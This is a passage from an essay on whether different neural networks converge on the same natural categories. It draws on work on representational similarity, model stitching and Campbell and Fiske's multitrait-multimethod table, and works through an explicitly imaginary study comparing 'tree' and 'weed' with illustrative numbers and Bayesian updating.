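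A follow-up, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), uses a simpler distance, the typical difference between the models' logits, which are the scores they turn into probabilities. If this distance is small enough, the representations must be close to linear transformations of each other. A small divergence also limits the logit distance if no answer has a probability below some minimum τ, but the limit is very loose:

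(logit distance)² ≤ [4(log τ)²/τ] × divergence.

A language model that chooses among 50,000 word fragments must give at least one a probability of 1/50,000 or less. The factor in square brackets is then at least 23 million, so even a divergence of one in a million would guarantee almost nothing.

This matters for readouts because developers often train a small "student" model to copy a larger "teacher" model's probabilities. Nielsen and colleagues found that students trained to minimise the divergence between their probabilities and the teacher's could match the teacher's predictions but lose concepts that a weighted sum could recover from the teacher. Students trained to match the logits preserved these concepts better. So if a simple readout fails, the investigator should try a more flexible one before concluding that the information is missing. A very flexible readout could compute the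 category itself, so the investigator should also check that it outperforms the same readout applied to an untrained network.

### Consistency and truth

These results concern a network's last layer before the output. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, extend them to earlier layers. They assume that the best-trained versions of a model all give the same outputs, and that the layers after the one being compared stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of at most 1 + *L*. Under these assumptions, the versions' representations at that layer match, after a rotation, reflection or shift, to within an error proportional to √(2*L* + *L*²).

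This is useful for categories because rotations, reflections and shifts preserve clusters. But the permitted error grows quickly as the later layers distort distances more. The square root is 0.14 for a distortion of 1 per cent and 0.46 for 10 per cent.

Nelson and colleagues also distinguish statistical from structural identifiability. A representation is statistically identifiable if training produces the same one every time, and structurally identifiable if it matches the hidden factors that generated the data. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) makes a similar distinction between comparing two learned representations and comparing one with the truth. A learner could produce the same wrong category every time, or have the right factors but mix them differently in each run.

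Independent component analysis can often undo such mixing by finding directions whose values are statistically independent. Nelson and colleagues applied it to a large network trained on microscope images of cells, and it separated biological differences from differences between laboratory batches. If applying this method to two learners removes their disagreement, they probably had the same information in different forms.

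### One skull, two networks

Networks can even produce identical outputs when their internal processing is organised differently. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes the position of a point and returns its colour, so the picture shows everything the network can do. One network came from Picbreeder, a website where people repeatedly chose which images would produce the next generation. The other started from random weights in an equivalent architecture and was trained by gradient descent to reproduce the finished picture.

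They then drew each internal unit's response as an image. In the Picbreeder network, left–right symmetry appeared early, and separate units corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network's patterns were irregular and became symmetrical only at the output. Changing a single weight in the Picbreeder network could open the mouth or make the skull wink, while changing one in the trained network only distorted the picture.

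The trained network still looked disorganised when Kumar and colleagues examined the main directions of variation instead of individual units, and when they changed the weights in random directions. They were checking whether the network contained the same features in a rotated form, which would have made this another case of the same information arranged differently.

The experiment is good evidence that identical behaviour doesn't require identical organisation, but it is small. Each network draws a single image, and people guided one of the two searches, so their preferences may have favoured networks with features they recognise. An investigator who looked for a category of eyes inside these networks would find it in one and perhaps not in the other, although both draw the same eyes. This disagreement would be about how the networks produce the picture rather than what it shows.

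### Matching clusters without matching information

Tests that join two networks can have the opposite problem and hide a real disagreement. In model stitching, an experimenter connects the first part of one network to the last part of another through a small adjustable layer, and trains only that layer. When the combined network performs as well as the second network did originally, researchers have often concluded that the two networks represent similar information. *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (Smith, Mannering and Marcu, 2025) shows that matching performance doesn't establish this similarity.

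Smith and colleagues trained one network to recognise plain patches of colour and another to recognise grey handwritten digits. They then stitched the first part of the colour network to the last part of the digit network, and trained the connecting layer to match each colour with a digit. The combined network classified the colours with 100 per cent accuracy, compared with the digit network's 99 per cent on digits, although the colour network's images contained no digits. In another test, they replaced the first part of a network with clusters of random numbers, one cluster for each class. When they stitched these clusters into the later layers of an ImageNet classifier, it also reached 100 per cent accuracy.

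Smith and colleagues think the stitching probably worked because the representations were well clustered. The connecting layer then only has to send each cluster to a place the second network already assigns to some class. A failed stitch is also hard to interpret, because either no suitable connection exists or training didn't find one.

Readouts have a similar weakness. If every dog in the photographs is on grass, a readout for dogs can succeed on a network that detects only grass. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2025) proposes a stricter version of stitching that addresses this problem. For each image, they start from random noise and adjust it until the first network's representation of it almost exactly matches that of the original. They train the connecting layer on these artificial images and test it on ordinary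 ones. If the second network relies on features that the first does not represent, it represents the artificial images differently from the originals, and the connection tends to fail. This version distinguished networks that ordinary stitching had made appear similar.

### Several good classifications

In *The Disorder of Things* (1993), the philosopher John Dupré argues that there are many equally legitimate ways to classify the same things. On this view, which he calls promiscuous realism, the similarities between things are real, but which of them matter depends on the purpose of the classification. For example, botanists traditionally put onions and garlic in the lily family, while cooks classify them separately from lilies. Dupré's view allows both classifications to be correct, since both are based on real similarities.

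If Dupré is right, agreement should be high among learners with similar purposes and low between learners with different purposes. Learners that predict how animals hunt might group the lion with the shark, while learners that predict anatomy might group it with the domestic cat.

The average similarity between learners can't show whether they fall into separate groups. Suppose there are six learners in two groups of three, with a similarity of 0.9 within each group and 0.4 between groups. Six of the 15 pairs are within a group and nine are between groups, so the average is 0.6. Six learners that all found the same classification imperfectly could also average 0.6, with every pair scoring about the same. To distinguish these cases, an investigator has to look at the scores for individual pairs.

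Two groups could also form because the learners in each share a developer or data. To test this, an experimenter can train a new learner with one group's objective and the other group's data and architecture. Pluralism predicts that the new learner will join the group that shares its objective. It also predicts that each classification should help with its own task on new data, and that a learner trained for both tasks should be able to use both.

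Learners may also disagree at only some levels of detail. Wimsatt describes systems that have a robust outer boundary but divide into quite different parts depending on the criterion. For example, learners might agree on where an animal ends, but one might divide it by tissue, another by function and another by how its parts move. All the learners would then support the boundary, but only some would support each set of parts.

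Pluralism can be used to excuse any disagreement among learners, because almost any grouping is useful for some purpose, even Franklin-Hall's grouping of three ceiling fans and a geranium. The predictions about new learners and new data keep pluralism from being an empty excuse.

### Artefacts of some learners

If none of these explanations fits, the category may be an artefact of the learners that have it. Researchers can test this by finding inputs where the category appears without the feature that might be standing in for it, or the feature appears without the category. For example, if the learners' "dog" category actually picks out animals on grass, the learners should reject dogs on carpets and accept sheep in fields.

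In one such test, Funke and colleagues trained a network to distinguish images that contain a closed outline from images in which every line is open. It was right 99.95 per cent of the time, compared with about 88 per cent for people, but it did little better than guess when the researchers changed the width or colour of the lines. A second network, which could see only small patches of each image, still reached almost 90 per cent accuracy on the original task, often by detecting the loose end of a short line, which occurred only in the open outlines. The first network correctly classified some images that the second got wrong, so it must have relied on something else, but it had evidently not learned what people mean by a closed shape.

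An artefact stops being useful when the incidental feature it depends on is gone, unlike one of several good classifications. A category based on grass will fail indoors, but a classification of animals by how they hunt should still help to predict hunting in a new place.

Investigators should blame a disagreement on a weak sensor or an unsuitable objective only if the prediction that follows from that explanation comes true. Those who like a category will be tempted to explain away every disagreement like this, much as biologists blamed differences in set-up for results that didn't fit the mesosome. If the learner that disagrees could have detected the category, had a use for it and contains no trace of it, its disagreement should get nearly the full weight of 8.5 to 1.

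### Learning from a breakdown

Disagreement can also show where a result applies and what produces it. Wimsatt points out that if two instruments detect the same thing but give different results, the investigator has to find something that could produce both results, and may learn about both the thing and the instruments.

Wimsatt gives the example of satellite pictures of Mars. Combining many pictures strengthened whatever stayed in the same place and removed random noise, but it also removed Mars's moon Deimos, which was in a different place in each picture. The scientists knew that Deimos existed, so they changed the processing to recover it. Keeping only the categories that every learner shares could remove real ones in the same way.

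Houkes and colleagues suggest that negative findings may be the main benefit of rebuilding a model in a completely different framework. One of their examples is Kevin Zollman's model of how scientists share information, in which a community can be more likely to settle on the better of two theories if its members communicate less. Several other models supported Zollman's results, but one that represented scientists as exchanging arguments did not. Its builders traced the difference to assumptions the earlier models lacked, which helped specify the kinds of inquiry to which Zollman's results apply.

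Disagreement among learners can also be informative. Many hoverflies are harmless but have yellow and black stripes like a wasp's. Image networks with any architecture or objective might group them with wasps, while a network trained on the insects' DNA would group them with other flies. If removing the stripes from the pictures made the image networks stop grouping hoverflies with wasps, that would show that the category is limited to learners that can see the stripes. It would also be a clue to the category's origin, since hoverflies evolved the stripes because they deceive predators that hunt by sight.

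## A complete assessment, worked with numbers

An investigator might suspect that "tree" is a natural category and "weed" is not, because an oak is a tree wherever it grows, while a plant is a weed only where somebody doesn't want it. To check, the investigator might test both categories on the same learners. The study below is imaginary, and its figures are illustrative.

### The claim and the learners

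The investigator claims that "tree" is a categorical bottleneck in Franklin-Hall's sense, a category that would serve most inquirers whose aims and abilities are somewhat like ours. This is plausible because tall woody plants cast shade, break the wind and live for decades, so people with quite different interests have reasons to group them together. The investigator does not claim that trees are a group by descent, which could be rejected without the study because an oak is more closely related to a daisy than to a pine.

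Three learners, all transformers, take part:

- The photo learner trained on web photographs with a contrastive objective, matching two croppings of the same picture.
- The depth learner trained on laser scans that people had made of gardens and parks. Its objective was reconstruction, which means filling in points that the experimenter had hidden.
- The text learner trained on books and web pages by predicting the next word.

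The test uses 300 new plants, each of a different species. Each plant has a photograph, a depth scan and a written description that avoids the words "tree" and "weed". A learner's tree score for a plant is how close the plant lies to the average of 50 example trees in that learner's representation. The weed score is calculated the same way, using 50 plants that gardeners have reported as weeds. Every learner has its own set of examples, so one odd example can't make them all agree. The investigator chose the layers in advance. Each plant gets six scores, which the investigator correlates across the 300 plants.

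### Campbell and Fiske's table

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, designed a table for a similar problem in psychology, where a test score depends partly on the trait the test is meant to measure and partly on the method. In one of their examples, schoolchildren rated their classmates. The ratings for courtesy had a correlation of 0.74 with the ratings for honesty, but only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings evidently depended more on whether the children liked a classmate than on how courteous that classmate was.

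A researcher can expose this problem by measuring several traits with several methods and putting all the correlations in one table. Here, categories replace traits and learners replace methods.

| | Photo: tree | Photo: weed | Depth: tree | Depth: weed | Text: tree | Text: weed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo: tree | (0.93) | | | | | |
| Photo: weed | 0.48 | (0.88) | | | | |
| Depth: tree | *0.62* | 0.10 | (0.90) | | | |
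| Depth: weed | 0.08 | *0.12* | 0.44 | (0.70) | | |
| Text: tree | *0.70* | 0.22 | *0.55* | 0.09 | (0.91) | |
| Text: weed | 0.25 | *0.32* | 0.06 | *0.10* | 0.41 | (0.85) |

The table contains four kinds of correlation:

- Same category, same learner (in brackets). These are reliabilities. The investigator retrains the learner from a new random start, uses new examples and checks whether the scores come out the same.
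- Same category, different learners (in italics). These measure the agreement that the argument for naturalness depends on. Campbell and Fiske call them validity values.
- Different categories, same learner (0.48, 0.44 and 0.41). A high value means either that the two categories really overlap or that the learner has a bias affecting both.
- Different categories, different learners (the remaining six). The two scores have neither a category nor a learner in common, so these values show how much correlation to expect from everything else.

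Campbell and Fiske give four criteria for reading the table. The validity values should be significantly above zero and large enough to be worth pursuing. Each should be higher than the correlations between different categories in different learners, and also higher than those between different categories in the same learner. The pattern of correlations among the categories should be the same whichever learners supply the scores.

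Wimsatt regards the first criterion as a test of robustness. The comparisons between categories guard against methods agreeing only because they are insensitive to what they are supposed to measure.

### Why "tree" passes and "weed" fails

The learners' tree scores correlate with one another at 0.55 to 0.70, all above 0.48, the highest correlation between tree and weed scores within any one learner. Tree scores from untrained copies of the learners correlate at only 0.08 on average, so most of the agreement comes from training.

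The weed scores correlate across learners at 0.32, 0.12 and 0.10. With 300 plants, a correlation has to exceed about 0.11 to be significant at the 5 per cent level, so 0.10 isn't significant and 0.12 only just is. All three are well below the correlations between tree and weed scores within a learner. A weed score therefore depends more on which learner produced it than on what it is supposed to measure.

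Each learner's data could plausibly make trees and weeds seem similar for a different reason. People tend to photograph trees and weeds from a distance with untidy greenery behind them, and garden flowers in close-up. In a depth scan, trees and weeds both have ragged outlines. In text, people write about cutting down trees and digging up weeds. If trees and weeds really overlapped, one learner's tree scores would correlate with another learner's weed scores. In the comparisons involving the depth learner, those correlations are only 0.06 to 0.10, so the overlap comes mostly from the individual learners' biases.

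Between the photo and text learners, however, the corresponding values are 0.22 and 0.25. People chose what to photograph and what to write about, which may have given these two learners a common bias. Campbell and Fiske point out that such an overlap raises every correlation between two methods, including the validity values, so researchers should look at how far a validity value is above the others. For trees, the photo and text learners agree most, but their agreement is only about 0.47 above the average of the other two values. Agreement between the photo and depth learners is better evidence because it is 0.53 above the average of its corresponding values.

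Campbell and Fiske suggest three explanations when two methods fail to agree: neither measures the trait, only one does, or the trait isn't a single thing. A depth scan can't record whether a gardener wanted the plant, so the depth learner probably can't detect weeds, and its disagreement counts for little. The photo and text learners might both pick up something about what gardeners want, but their agreement is still weak, so "weed" may be a different category in each learner. In *The Method in Multitrait-Multimethod (MT-MM)*, Fiske (1997) warns that a construct only one method can measure may be inseparable from that method.

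Real categories have failed in similar ways. In the 1930s a psychologist compared three subtests of "social intelligence" with three subtests of general mental ability. The social subtests correlated with one another at 0.23 to 0.31, but each correlated at 0.31 to 0.48 with the general subtest that involved similar activities. Campbell and Fiske conclude that the data completely fail to establish social intelligence as a separate trait.

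Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied the same reasoning to tests of language models. They ranked 53 models on each of 56 benchmarks and checked which benchmarks ranked them similarly. Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusing requests, a shared format, such as multiple choice, predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). Among benchmarks for social bias, a test of gender bias usually agreed better with the same benchmark's test of racial bias than with another benchmark's test of gender bias. They caution that weak agreement doesn't prove a benchmark is badly made, since a concept like bias may have several dimensions.

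### Problems with judging the table by eye

Campbell and Fiske thought summary statistics were neither necessary nor appropriate at the time, because they wanted researchers to use the table to improve their tests rather than to give a final verdict. Schmitt and Stults's *Methodology Review* describes three objections that other researchers soon raised.

The criteria don't measure how clearly a category passes. The narrowest margin for trees is 0.11, the difference between the depth and text learners' agreement (0.55) and the depth learner's correlation between trees and weeds (0.44). With 300 plants, the standard error is about 0.06, so the margin is less than two standard errors. In *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) recommend comparing averages with a formal test. Here the average agreement is 0.62 for trees and 0.18 for weeds, and the average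 correlation within a learner is 0.44.

Judging by eye also confuses bias with random error, because an unreliable score correlates poorly with everything. The usual correction divides a correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. The depth learner's weed scores have a reliability of 0.70, so its correlation between trees and weeds rises from 0.44 to 0.44/√(0.90 × 0.70) = 0.55. The depth learner's agreement with the text learner about trees rises from 0.55 to 0.61, so "tree" still passes because 0.61 exceeds 0.55. If the weed scores had a reliability of 0.50, the corrected correlation between trees and weeds would be 0.66, and "tree" would fail this comparison even though the tree scores were the same.

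The remaining objection is that the criteria rest on the unstated assumptions that the methods' biases are unrelated to one another and to the traits, and that these biases affect every trait equally. The photo and text learners probably violate the first assumption. Statisticians have developed models that estimate the effects of traits and methods separately. But Marsh and colleagues report that the model closest to Campbell and Fiske's reasoning often fails to give a usable answer, even on simulated data designed to suit it, and that experts disagree about which model to use instead.

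A table with only two categories has just one pair to compare, so the investigator can't test the fourth criterion, which concerns the pattern of relations among categories. The table also shows only that the learners distinguish trees from weeds, which they might do just by noticing which plants are tall. Adding "tall plant" as a third category would test this, since sunflowers and maize are tall plants that aren't trees, and saplings are short trees.

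### What a pass says about naturalness

The table fits Franklin-Hall's definition best because it shows whether learners with different objectives and sensors arrive at the same category. It doesn't show whether the learners would predict worse without the category, or whether the category meets Wentworth and Lorell's two conditions for a natural latent.

The table can't establish realism either, since learners may share a category only because it is useful to all of them. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a forum post, compares such categories to the similar bodies of sharks and dolphins, which both need to move quickly through water. It also warns that agreement may be fragile. An image classifier and a person usually agree about apples, but a barely visible change to the picture can make the classifier label it a toaster. If a similar change made the photo learner classify a daisy as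 a tree, its category would differ from ours in a way that 300 ordinary photographs didn't reveal.

### Putting a probability on "tree"

Suppose that before the study the investigator thinks there is a 0.2 probability that "tree" is a natural category in Franklin-Hall's sense. The most plausible rival explanation for the learners' agreement is that humans selected the data. The investigator thinks there is a 0.3 chance that this selection would produce the agreement if the category isn't natural. For simplicity, assume that the learners always agree on a natural category and that nothing except human selection could make them agree on an unnatural one.

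Of 1,000 such categories, 200 are natural, and all of them pass. Of the other 800, 240 pass because of selection. "Tree" is one of the 440 that pass, so the probability that it is natural is 200/440, or about 0.45. The shared cause limits the probability to this value, so training more learners on material that people selected would not raise it. Dropping either simplifying assumption would lower it.

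The investigator trains another depth learner with the same architecture and objective as the first, but on scans from an aircraft that flies evenly spaced straight lines over open country and records whatever lies below. The new learner counts as finding the category if its tree scores correlate more strongly with each of the other learners' tree scores than with its own weed scores.

The investigator estimates a 0.8 probability that this learner will find the category if it is natural. The estimate is not higher because scans from the air may miss some trees. If selection caused the earlier agreement, the probability is 0.1, which is above zero because people planted some of the trees and cleared the land around others.

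The new learner would find 160 of the 200 natural categories and 24 of the 240 that owe their agreement to selection. If it finds "tree", the probability that the category is natural rises to 160/184, or about 0.87. If it doesn't, the category is one of the 40 natural categories or 216 selection categories that the learner would miss, and the probability falls to 40/256, or about 0.16. The chance that the learner finds "tree" is 184/440, or about 42 per cent, so the investigator can't be confident of the result in advance, and either result would change the probability considerably.

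The figure of 0.3 for human selection is little more than a guess, so the investigator should repeat the calculation with others.

| Chance that selection produces the agreement if "tree" isn't natural | After the first three learners | If the new learner agrees | If it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.53 |
| 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.36 |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.87 | 0.16 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.77 | 0.08 |
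| 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.69 | 0.06 |

With only the first three learners, the verdict depends mostly on the investigator's prior belief about selection. If the new learner agrees, "tree" is more likely natural than not in every row, but the probability reaches 0.95 only if the chance of selection is about 0.1 or less. If it disagrees, only someone who already thought selection very unlikely would still consider "tree" slightly more likely natural than not.

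The result depends just as much on how free the new scans are of human influence. If the aircraft had flown over landscaped parkland, the chance of finding a category produced by selection might be 0.4 instead of 0.1. Agreement would then raise the probability from 0.45 to only about 0.63.

### A form for reporting the study

A short form with seven entries lets readers check the reasoning and substitute their own estimates. Before calculating any scores, the investigator should complete the first five entries and write down what would count against the claim.

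| Entry | For "tree" |
|---|---|
| Claim | "Tree" would serve most inquirers whose aims and abilities are somewhat like ours. The claim isn't about descent. |
| Rivals | Human selection of the data (a 0.3 chance of producing the agreement if the claim is false); height mistaken for the category |
| Variations | Sensors, data and objective all differ among the first three learners. Only the training data differ between the two depth learners. |
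| Shared causes | People selected the first three training sets. All the learners are transformers trained by gradient descent, and all face the same 300 plants. |
| Measure and baseline | Correlation between category scores, with the layers fixed in advance. Unrelated scores would average zero, and untrained learners average 0.08. |
| Result | Average agreement of 0.62, against 0.44 between categories within a learner. Probability 0.45, rising to 0.87 if the aerial-scan learner agrees and falling to 0.16 if it doesn't. |
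| What would change the verdict | Tree scores that match "tall plant" scores equally well; signs that people shaped most of the scanned land; learners that predict just as well without the category |
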